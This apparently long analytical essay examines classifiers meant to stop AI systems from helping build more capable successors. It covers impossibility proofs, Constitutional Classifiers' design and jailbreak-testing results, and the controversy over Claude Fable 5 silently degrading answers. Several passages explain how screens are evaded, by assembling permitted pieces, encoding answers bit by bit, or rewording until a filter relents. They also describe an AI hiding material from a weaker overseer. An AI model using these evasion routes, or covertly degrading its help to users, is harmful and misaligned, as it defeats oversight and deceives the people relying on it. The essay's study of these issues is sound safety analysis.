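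Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until somebody exploited them. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. This is a good reason for caution, but that flaw was already present in working software. Exploiting the theorem about requests would require a model that looks for locked instructions and solves them, and a developer trying to keep a system safe has no reason to build one.

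They also use the theorems to criticise the proposal by Bengio and colleagues to have one Scientist AI suggest experiments and a more powerful one check them. They argue that even the more powerful system might miss some dangers, and that if the first system is trustworthy, it isn't clear why anyone needs the second. The second argument is weaker when the danger is a successor system, because a perfectly honest Scientist AI could still give a careless customer a correct and dangerous recipe for building one, which a second system could usefully check.

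*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) proposes avoiding the problem by combining the probabilities that several models assign to outputs, instead of inspecting the outputs. This could help against hidden material that only one of the models would add. It would help much less when a customer openly asks for a training recipe, because all the models might give similar, equally useful answers.

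### When the author knows more than the judge

In the puzzle proofs, the filter fails because someone else has or can work out information that the filter can't get. Christiano had raised a more general version of this difficulty, the informed oversight problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a weaker agent, A, that produces an output, and a stronger agent, B, that scores it. B tries to make the score reflect the output's true value. If B estimates that value at least as well as A could, A can't expect to gain by producing something worse. But if A knows something about the output that B doesn't, A may be able to raise the score without raising the value.

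Even a reviewer smarter than the AI it screens can miss why the AI chose an output. A child with a calculator can multiply two large primes, and a professor who sees only the product may be unable to recover them. Similarly, an AI might choose a training example because of an effect it has noticed, while a more capable reviewer sees an ordinary example and has no reason to suspect anything. The reviewer needs to know what the AI knew when choosing the output, but doesn't need to foresee every consequence, which nobody could do.

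If a system is honest, the reviewer can ask it what somebody could build with its output. A restricted system with no goals of its own might give a fair answer, but it could still be wrong, as the forecasting models were when they underestimated large changes. Informed oversight is hardest when a system hides material in its work, because that system would also have a reason to lie about it.

The problem is part of a wider dispute over whether checking work is easier than producing it. Optimists about oversight can point to cases where it plainly is. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. A computer can verify a mathematical proof that nobody could have found in a lifetime. AlphaEvolve's automatic scoring also depends on checking being easier than producing.

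In each of these cases, someone has a quick test for the property they care about. AlphaEvolve's scoring function can show that a new program is faster, but not what else people could do with it. Checking an output for the property a successor screen is meant to detect can be harder than producing the output. A user can get a training recipe within minutes, but checking what it produces may take weeks of training.

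The code's author could do some of the checking by supplying a proof with the code. Engineers have verified whole operating-system kernels this way. Proof works well for exact requirements, such as never opening a network connection. The requirement that code not help anyone build a more capable AI is not exact enough, because whether the code helps depends on the customer's other software, data and chips.

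### Permitted pieces that make a forbidden whole

A screen can judge every output correctly and still fail if a user combines several of them. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, write the general case as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

Suppose a forbidden text consists of three permitted pieces, each of which also appears in a hundred harmless texts. A user who knows how the pieces fit together can obtain them in three separate conversations and assemble the forbidden text without any output breaking the screen's rule. If the operator bans the three pieces as well, the screen will also block up to 300 harmless texts.

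The pieces could in theory be as small as single letters, which any useful system must be able to write. But a user who receives only letters gets no help, because arranging them into w requires already knowing w. Larger pieces leave less for the user to work out. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that combining pieces can require a good deal of knowledge and that the risk has to be judged case by case.

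In machine learning, much of the structure is public. Textbooks and open-source projects show how a model, an optimizer, a data loader and a training loop fit together, so a user who lacks one good component may know exactly where it goes. But many of the components are public too, and getting those from a restricted system adds little.

Glukhov and colleagues wrote about deliberate attackers, but the same formula applies to a successor AI that nobody planned. Whoever eventually combines the pieces supplies the structure. In that case, no account shows a suspicious pattern, and reading each user's intentions correctly wouldn't help.

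If a screen lets a system give even two different answers, each answer can carry one bit of information, so enough answers could in principle carry any file. This would be very slow. A one-megabyte file would need about eight million answers, half the total number of exchanges in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026. An operator who looked at the volume of requests would have a good chance of noticing this.

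Glukhov and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a screen on single answers of limited length must either allow everything or block everything. They assume that the system can apply any reversible encoding a user wants, and that the screen has access only to the answer, not to information about which encodings the user can reverse. Any innocent-looking answer could then be an encoded version of a forbidden one. Many real screens also process the request, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that the strict result doesn't cover them. The composition problem remains even for those screens. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating screening as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users, rather than expecting a better classifier to solve it.

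### Worst cases and ordinary use

Computer security has had impossibility proofs for decades. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review several problems in malware analysis that researchers have proved undecidable, including detecting viruses, matching a program against known templates, and finding behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Companies still sell virus detectors, and according to Evans, they balance false alarms that annoy customers against viruses that get through. Cohen had already observed in 1984 that any given virus can be caught by some detector, but that no detector can catch every virus.

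*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an early version of the paper on superintelligence, similarly concedes that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety and are confident, for practical purposes, that nothing disastrous will happen. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

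As is often pointed out, all these proofs concern the worst case and don't measure ordinary performance. A proof that every screen makes some mistakes is compatible with a recall of 99.9% or of 10%, and an operator can find out which is closer only by measuring. Amer and colleagues agree that their theorem sets no minimum for a screen's average error.

But a good average can also mislead, because attackers don't send average requests. Amer and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Let α be the share of requests that come from attackers, σ the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the screen, and λ the least harm that such an output does. The expected harm per request is then at least

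α × σ × λ

however rarely the screen makes mistakes with everyone else. Suppose that one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker and that 10% of those succeed. Out of ten million requests, 1,000 are attacks and 100 forbidden outputs get through. The operator could truthfully report that the screen misses a dangerous output only once in every 100,000 requests. If the outputs are training recipes that anyone can copy and pass on, the first of those 100 could do most of the harm.

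## How well do existing screens perform when measured?

Most published measurements are of screens that block help with weapons. Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's screen for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, is a good example because Anthropic has published how often the screen refuses requests, how much compute it adds, and the results of thousands of hours of attempts to break it.

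### From written rules to a blocked answer

The screen starts from a constitution, a written list of the kinds of content a model may and may not produce. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the first version, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes the second, contrasts college chemistry homework with making Schedule 1 chemicals, those the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly.

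Claude uses these rules to write many requests and answers, some allowed and some forbidden. The developers add variety by translating them into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). They train classifiers on the results and on a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor, which helps reduce false positives. When a new kind of jailbreak appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

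The first version had one classifier for requests and another for answers. The second, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, judges each answer together with its request, and it begins with a much cheaper check. As a language model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that turns these numbers into an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful:

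p = σ(w·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, w is the list of weights the probe gives them, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The probe makes a new estimate for every word or word fragment and averages the recent ones, so a single odd word doesn't trigger it. It adds very little computation, because the model has already calculated the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per word fragment, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

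The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores, before any squeezing:

z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

If the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the combined score is −0.25. With a threshold of 0, the screen would release the answer. Combining the scores works better than using either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

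If the combined score is too high, the system blocks the rest of the answer, even partway through a sentence. Developers can also add instructions that steer the model's response, as Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the AI industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists other responses, including human review, ending the session and, in severe cases, contacting law enforcement.

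### Refusals, costs and hours of testing

The main test of each version was whether people could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions.

| Version | Refusals on ordinary traffic | Extra computation | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Too many for practical use | Too much for practical use | Over 3,000 hours, no universal jailbreak |
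| First version, February 2025 | 0.38 percentage points more than without the screen | 23.7% | About 3,700 hours, one universal jailbreak and one borderline case |
| Second version, January 2026 | 0.05% of queries | About 1% | About 1,736 hours, no universal jailbreak |

The drop in refusals is probably smaller than the 87% given in Anthropic's announcement. The figure of 0.38 points comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and it was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system refused 0.073% of ordinary traffic, and the new screen refuses about a third fewer queries than that. The reduction in computation is much clearer, since the new screen needs only 3.5% as much as the rebuilt system.

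The closest thing to a recall figure comes from a test of the first version on 10,000 jailbreak prompts that Anthropic had generated. Without the classifiers, 86% of the prompts worked, and with them, 4.4% did. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But Anthropic already knew how to write these attacks, and human testers can invent others.

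In the human tests, Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning methods that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the rebuilt older system and one in 198,000 on the new one. At the old rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average in the second test, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The new screen is probably stronger, but this is weak evidence. Expert testers outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

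The tests also use a proxy for harm. Language models graded each answer against a list of criteria, and an answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an unguarded model's answer. This method is reasonable when experts broadly agree on what a dangerous answer contains.

None of these figures measures the screen's recall in ordinary use, because nobody knows how many dangerous requests it missed. A screen can also fail because it isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off blocking and logging for contractors' conversations. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check that traffic, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

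### When a model assesses its own conversations

In October 2026, Anthropic described a different kind of screen that covers many sorts of misuse (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). It adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, telling Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the conversation is still in the model's working memory.

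The researchers tested the method on Claude Fable 5 by comparing the model's assessments with the flags of a stronger classifier. With false positives held to 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations the classifier flagged and 94% of the most urgent cases. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes.

Suppose 1,000 conversations are truly harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them and nothing else. Self-assessment flags 78% of those 800, or 624. If it misses all the other 200 harmful conversations, its true recall is about 62%. If it flags all 200, its true recall is about 82%, but those 200 correct flags would count as false positives in the test.

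The lower figure is more likely if the two models miss the same things. The Chinese news report *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (凤凰网, 2026) explains that Claude learned to write the assessments from examples by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and can miss what that model misses. Still, since June, self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

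凤凰网 also gives results for four model sizes. At the same false positive rate, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. In another experiment, the researchers removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Recall on the missing category barely fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% or higher.

This is encouraging for anyone who has to screen a new category with few examples, and it fits an earlier benchmark. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* tested older models on 11 categories of harm and found that simply asking a general-purpose model whether a question was harmful worked much better than specialised commercial screens. It is doubtful that this result would carry over to training recipes. A capable model has already learned a great deal about fraud and why it is wrong, but a good training recipe has no victim or deception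 for the model to detect.

Self-assessment works better for finding misuse afterwards than for blocking it. According to 凤凰网, using it as a live filter reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because people could tell when the filter had stopped them and try again. Anthropic instead groups self-assessment flags by organisation each night and sends accounts with repeated serious flags to its safety team. The system has caught attempts to extract Claude's reasoning for distillation. A late warning may be enough for a large distillation campaign, which takes many thousands of exchanges, but a customer who asked for a two-page training recipe would already have it.

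### Screening DNA for what it does

Constitutional Classifiers mostly have to recognise forbidden information, while a screen for successor systems has to assess what an artifact would do. The nearest tested equivalent is in biology, where companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer's sequence resembles that of a known pathogen or toxin. But a protein's function depends largely on its shape, and AI design tools can propose quite different sequences that should fold into a similar shape. Such a sequence might produce a protein with the same dangerous function but differ too much from the original for the screen to flag it.

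Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested four screening tools in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins, according to heise online's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*. Thousands of the variants got past the screens. The researchers then worked with the screening companies on software updates, which greatly improved detection, according to co-author Eric Horvitz's page for *The Paraphrase Project*.

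A follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the improvement lasted when 5,505 sequences of concern and 1,036 harmless ones were cut into short fragments. Two of the four updated tools performed about as well as they had on whole sequences, until the fragments became very short. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one flagged too many harmless ones, but alternative versions of both did better. These results don't measure overall recall, because the researchers had chosen redesigned proteins that at least three of the tools could already detect when whole.

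The updated screens still compare sequences, and they detect fewer fragments as resemblance to the original falls. Laboratory work with harmless proteins suggests that today's design tools may not be good enough to make proteins that both keep their function and evade the updated screens. If design tools improve, screens will need to predict function directly, and Wittmann and colleagues report that no such screen is ready for use.

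The labels in these studies are partly predictions, because the researchers used the predicted structures of the redesigned proteins to pick out those that would probably still work. This is much cheaper than making and testing thousands of proteins, but a screen could score well by agreeing with the structure predictor about proteins that don't actually work.

The study gives some reason to hope that screens for AI development content could catch disguised copies. A renamed and rearranged version of a known training recipe is a little like a redesigned toxin, because there is an original to compare it with, and developers can train a screen on many altered versions. An entirely new architecture has no original. Biologists at least know some of the physical rules that any working protein must obey, and *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that models can learn these rules well enough to screen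 by function. It proposes starting with toxins as the most manageable case. Complete recipes for training large general-purpose models might be a similar starting point in machine learning, but nobody has comparable rules for telling which new designs will work.

### What carries over to AI development

The engineering used to screen for weapons content carries over fairly well. A developer could train a probe to detect discussions of model training, send the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, and judge each answer together with its request. There is no obvious reason this would cost more than weapons screening.

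The training examples are a harder problem. Weapons experts can list the forbidden substances and procedures, and the developer can have a model produce thousands of labelled examples from that list. If the rule were instead to block training recipes that would substantially improve on public ones, Claude could write thousands of plausible recipes but couldn't label which ones worked. If the developer labelled them all as dangerous, the classifier would learn to recognise text about advanced training. It would in effect screen by topic and make the same errors as before on the bug fix and the agent code.

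Developers also disagree about what belongs on the list. Anthropic's screen for frontier model development covers work such as building pretraining pipelines and designing AI chips, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that hardly any clear border separates such work from the rest of AI research, including much safety research.

Passing difficult cases to people may not help much either. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that human reviewers can judge ambiguous cases better than automated screens, although they are slow and may have to look at private material. That seems right when reviewers have to interpret a policy, but specialists may do no better than chance at predicting whether a new method will work, as happened when Wen and colleagues asked them to choose between competing research ideas.

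As of December 2026, no public benchmark appears to exist for detecting outputs that would help build a successor system, and no developer appears to have published a recall figure for such a screen. The Frontier Model Forum lists autonomous AI research among its three main areas of risk, but GovAI's August 2026 survey, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, concentrates on weapons and cyberattacks.

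### The missing benchmark

A benchmark for other kinds of misuse shows how part of the test could work. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) presents about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, a user splits a harmful task into three to thirteen requests that each look harmless. The benchmark also includes similar harmless tasks and versions in which the agent refuses, so a screen can't score well just by reacting to an alarming subject.

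Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished harmful transcripts of this kind from harmless ones well, with an AUC of 0.95. They were much worse at flagging harm at the right time, after the agent had committed to something harmful but before it had finished the task. A benchmark for successor systems would need similar sequences, because a screen fails if it recognises a training recipe only after releasing the last piece. Some sequences should be spread over several accounts, and some should have no malicious user.

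The dangerous examples would need labels based on measured results. Researchers could label a dataset by training a few standard models on it and comparing them with models trained on the best public alternative. They could label a scaffold by running the same tasks with and without it, and they would need to test an architecture at several sizes. A laboratory can safely try out a small training recipe, which is an advantage over weapons research, where it can't check instructions for a nerve agent by making some.

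The sets of worked solutions in the s1 study and the changes in Wang, Liu and colleagues' experiment records could be used to test screens, because their effects have already been measured. Labeling new examples would also be practical for small artifacts. At about seven H100-hours per training run, one run on each of 200 datasets would take 1,400 H100-hours, before any comparison runs. At the average compute per experiment in Wang and colleagues' records, 200 new experiments would take about 13,000 H100-hours. With 200 dangerous examples, a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Labels from small models could still be wrong for large ones.

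The designers could report recall separately for artifacts that cut the computation needed for a given result by 10%, 50%, and 90%. They then wouldn't have to agree on how large a gain counts as dangerous. Each label would also need a date, since the public alternatives keep improving.

The harmless examples should be as close as possible to the dangerous ones. The set should include the hospital's tumour program and the nearly identical program for training a language model. Some pairs would differ only in the user's later plans, so no screen that relies on the text could tell them apart. The benchmark should score those pairs separately, to show how many errors come from missing information and how many from a weak classifier.

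The test would also need many harmless examples. If a screen makes no errors on 6,000 of them, its designers can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 0.05%, the refusal rate of Anthropic's newest weapons screen. Most of these examples should come from real machine-learning work, since a screen can have a very low error rate on general conversation and still block many engineers. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar weakness in their probe, which flagged more harmless scientific requests than their other classifiers did.

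Pramod and colleagues report recall at a fixed false positive rate. They avoid the F1 score, a common measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, because it depends on the proportion of harmful examples in the test set. A screen with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have an F1 score of 0.94 if half the outputs were harmful, but less than 0.02 if one in 10,000 was. Their 10% limit on false positives may be acceptable for choosing transcripts to audit but is far too high for blocking answers. They also warn that benchmark results probably overstate real safety, since attackers can always try something new.

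To test for new methods, the benchmark would need artifacts that didn't exist when the developers trained the screen, including some that nobody has published, because an artifact adds little capability if users can already download it. But a collection of unpublished methods that are known to work would be very useful for building a successor system. Biologists have faced the same problem. Wittmann and colleagues withheld the sequences from their fragment study as a potential hazard, and researchers must request access from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit in Geneva. A similar body could hold the AI artifacts, run developers' screens on them and publish only the scores.

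## What happened when Anthropic deployed such a screen?

Anthropic deployed a screen for AI development work before any such benchmark existed. On June 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier language models. Anthropic did not mention the limits on AI development in the launch announcement, but described them on page 13 of a 319-page system card.

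### Weaker answers without notice

The screen targeted requests for help with frontier language models. Anthropic's examples were building a pretraining pipeline (the software that prepares text and feeds it to a model in the first and largest stage of training), building infrastructure to spread training across many chips, and designing AI chips. Anthropic soon rewrote this part of the card, but Willison (2026) quotes the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

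When a classifier flagged a request about one of the other subjects, the system passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. For flagged requests about AI development, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well, and the user would not know. Anthropic mentioned three ways to weaken the answers. It could change the request's text before the model received it, or use steering vectors, which are lists of numbers it adds to the model's activations to push the answer in a chosen direction. It could also fine-tune a small number of added parameters, as in LoRA, and presumably switch them on only for flagged requests.

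Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic as adding that Claude would still respond helpfully and that its behaviour would otherwise change very little.

Weakening a model in one subject without breaking it was evidently difficult. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. The version it launched did not increase the signs of distress. Users would also have noticed reasoning failures, which would have revealed the screen.

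Anthropic gave two main reasons for the screen. First, it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this danger was. Second, its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and a classifier could hold back the developers most willing to ignore the ban.

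In the same card, Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 was not close to substituting for the company's researchers and had not doubled the pace of the company's progress. Anthropic therefore restricted this use for its customers before it considered its own threshold for accelerated AI research met. The restriction is compatible with the conclusion, since a model can help a competitor a good deal without doubling anyone's pace.

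### Two days of objections

Critics objected within hours, and many were angrier about the secrecy than about the limits. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), the post that Willison was discussing, described the problem for a small developer whose travel app uses a custom model to rank search results. If Claude gave bad advice about that model, Ready could not tell whether Claude was confused, the problem had no solution, or a hidden restriction had applied. The restrictions were probably never aimed at travel apps, but the card did not define their scope clearly enough to reassure Ready.

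Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that critics also feared academic researchers could no longer benchmark the model, because a test of its machine learning skill might measure the weakened version without anyone realising. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is misaligned. The card gives his argument some support, because it lists Claude undermining research at other large AI developers as a risk.

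Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported criticism of the policy from former Anthropic employees and from AI safety experts who usually agree with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House technology policy adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reports that Anthropic's developer account, ClaudeDevs, announced a change late on June 10. From that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests flagged for cybersecurity and biology already did. API customers would also get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison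 (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

Anthropic revised the system card on June 11. The new description covers the same kinds of work and adds that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. It omits the 0.03% estimate and does not give a new one.

Few people probably used the visible version that week. On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

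### Why a visible screen has to be broader

ClaudeDevs defended the original choice by saying that a visible screen takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. An invisible screen can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives.

The argument about probing is sound, because a user whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 knows that the classifier flagged it and can reword the request until Fable 5 answers. If a screen stops 90% of attempts and each new wording has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. It could well be higher in practice, because users learn from each failure. Anthropic saw this effect when it tried its self-assessment method as a live filter.

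The operator can compensate for rewording by lowering the screen's threshold. Suppose a screen flags requests that score above 0.8, and a user rewords a forbidden request until its score drops from 0.9 to 0.7. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.6, the screen catches the new wording, but it also flags every harmless request that scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic says it deliberately has its cybersecurity classifiers flag some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these extra flagged requests a safety margin. As a result, a user who finds a small gap in the screen usually reaches only the harmless material at its edge. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release, accepting that this would frustrate users.

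A silent screen gives the user no such signal. The answer looks plausible whether or not the screen has acted, so the user has to work out whether the model could have done better. The user can run a data-loading program, time it and compare it with another model's version within minutes, but comparing training recipes may take an expensive training run. Silence is therefore most useful for artifacts whose quality is hard to judge, including many that a screen for successor systems is meant to catch.

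So with any given classifier, making the screen visible makes it somewhat less robust, and restoring that robustness reduces its precision. A better classifier would ease this conflict but would take longer to build, which is why time mattered in Anthropic's explanation. The company could have built a visible screen that was both robust and reasonably precise if it had been willing to release the model later.

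Silence also may not have been a large advantage. Anthropic used visible fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology, where a successful attacker could do more immediate harm and a hidden screen would seem most valuable. It may have avoided silence there because a quietly weakened answer to a doctor or a network engineer could be dangerous. And once the card had disclosed the silent limits, a well-funded competitor knew to compare Fable 5's answers with those of other models, which small developers were less able to do.

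### Errors that nobody can report

Anthropic's case for refusing silently depended on the screen making very few mistakes, but silence also makes mistakes harder to find. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov points out that users can work around a mistaken refusal if it is visible, but can't detect it if it is silent.

The visible version also lets users report the mistake to Anthropic, which they could hardly do if they didn't know that a classifier had intervened. ClaudeDevs listed a feedback command in Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool), a thumbs-down button on fallbacks in the company's apps, and an appeal form for API customers. It said these reports help Anthropic tune the classifiers.

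A biology error from the same week shows how easily users can spot a visible mistake. On June 10, a writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched to the weaker model. The next day, the same question got a normal answer. A user's report may or may not have led to the correction, but if the screen had acted silently, the writer would have had nothing to report except perhaps a poor answer.

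Anthropic could still have checked a silent screen by having its staff read a sample of the flagged requests. But the staff would have had the same text as the classifier, and text often doesn't reveal what a program is for. A reviewer who read the hospital's tumour program could easily have taken it for part of a language model. The hospital can explain its program's purpose in an appeal. Some appeals will be dishonest, so they need checking too, but they contain information that the original request may not.

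Hidden limits also affect people whose requests are never flagged. If the estimate was right, the limits would have affected about three requests in 10,000, but everyone who asked about machine learning would have had a reason to doubt a disappointing answer. A visible fallback confines the problem to flagged requests. It also addresses the objection about benchmarks, because the API response names the model that answered, so researchers can exclude the fallback model's results.

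### The screen since July

Anthropic still restricts help with AI development. It now describes the restriction in several places, and the descriptions differ. *Refusals and fallback*, its documentation for developers, labels the category "frontier_llm". *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains the restriction to ordinary users.

| Source | What the screen covers |
|---|---|
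| System card, June 2026 | Frontier language-model development, such as pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design |
| Developer documentation | Requests that could help someone develop competing AI models |
| Help page | A narrow set of frontier development tasks, such as distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design and low-level code for certain non-standard chips |

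The developer documentation uses a commercial test, but a cheap model for answering customers' questions might compete with one of Anthropic's small models without advancing AI. The help page's list is closer to the card's, but it leaves out pretraining pipelines and adds kernels for some chips. Both lists give only examples, so it isn't clear whether the screen itself has changed.

Judging from these descriptions, the screen works largely by topic, and it would have trouble with the three earlier pieces of code. AlphaEvolve's kernel rule might fit the descriptions, depending on whether Google's chips count as non-standard. The trivial data-loader fix might fit as work on a pretraining pipeline. The evolved agent code probably wouldn't fit, because none of the descriptions mentions scaffolds.

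The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so a programmer asking about a web page could trigger a fallback if the same project contains code for training a large model. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. API customers get a refusal unless they have set up fallbacks.

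A user whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 still has a capable assistant. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of the programming benchmark described earlier, Mythos 5 solved 80.3% of tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 69.2%. On the Diamond set of FrontierCode, another programming benchmark, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. The screen withholds only the stronger model's advantage over Opus 4.8, and nobody has published how large that advantage is for designing training systems.

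#### False positives and billing

ClaudeDevs warned in June that the visible screen would produce more false positives until Anthropic improved its classifiers. By September, the help page listed AI development, biology and distillation as the three categories with Anthropic's lowest false positive rates. The classifier may have improved a lot in three months, or the increase may have been small. Anthropic gives no rates for any of the three categories. The developer documentation refers to low volumes of false positives, which could just mean that few people make such requests.

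Anthropic may also be counting errors differently from its users. In the card for Fable 5.1, it describes false positives of its cybersecurity classifiers as uses that the classifiers are not intended to block. A harmless request inside the safety margin would then not count as a false positive, because the classifier blocks it on purpose. Anthropic seems to count this way in other categories too. Biology is one of the three categories with the lowest false-positive rates, yet the help page advises against using the Fable models for professional biology research because the screen covers so much of it.

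Biology is also the only area where Anthropic has published a measured improvement. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives. There appears to be no comparable figure for AI development.

Anthropic uses the low error rates to justify charging for refusals. Customers pay for a flagged request in these three categories even if the model refuses before writing anything, while such refusals are free in the other categories. The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. If every probe costs money, an operator can also let users see the screen's decisions without having to widen the screen's target as much.

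The charge should discourage someone who automatically tests a hundred thousand wordings, but it is unlikely to deter a company that can afford to train a frontier model, which is the kind of user this category is mainly aimed at. A customer whose harmless request triggers the screen also pays, first for the refusal and then for the weaker model's answer.

#### Which models have the screen

The help page covers Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, though the summary of the Fable 5.1 card mentions only the biology and cybersecurity safeguards. The screen is also used outside the Fable models. When Anthropic benchmarked Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards redirected tasks in frontier language-model development to Opus 5.

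It is unclear whether OpenAI or Google screens for the same kind of work. A lack of customer complaints would not show that they don't, because a silent screen produces no refusals to complain about.

### What the traffic estimate leaves out

Anthropic estimated that the screen would intervene in 0.03% of requests, or 300 in a million. Even if all 300 interventions were mistakes, the false positive rate across all traffic would be about 0.03%, so the estimate supports Anthropic's claim that most users would never encounter the screen.

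It is a much poorer guide to how the screen affects people who work on machine learning. Suppose nearly all the interventions fell on 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic. The screen would then affect about 30% of their requests. If they sent 3% of the traffic, it would affect about 1%. Anthropic has not published what share of the traffic they send.

Safeguards can interrupt programming tasks far more often than average. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Fable 5's safeguards interrupted 20.9% of attempts and passed them to Opus 4.8. That figure covers all the safeguards, and those for cybersecurity may well account for most of it.

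The estimate is also compatible with almost any recall. Suppose 200 of the million requests really would help someone build a frontier model. The 300 flags might include all 200, which would make recall 100% and two in three flags correct, or only 20, which would make recall 10% and one in 15 flags correct. Anthropic has not published the recall or the share of correct flags for either the silent version or the visible one. The system card reports attempts by outside testers to break the cybersecurity safeguards but lists no such tests for AI development.

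Recall would be hard to measure even with full access to the traffic, because Anthropic would have to find the dangerous requests that the screen missed. If there were 180 of them among the 999,700 unflagged requests, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests would contain about two, and a reviewer would still have to recognise them.

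## What does blocking cost legitimate machine-learning work?

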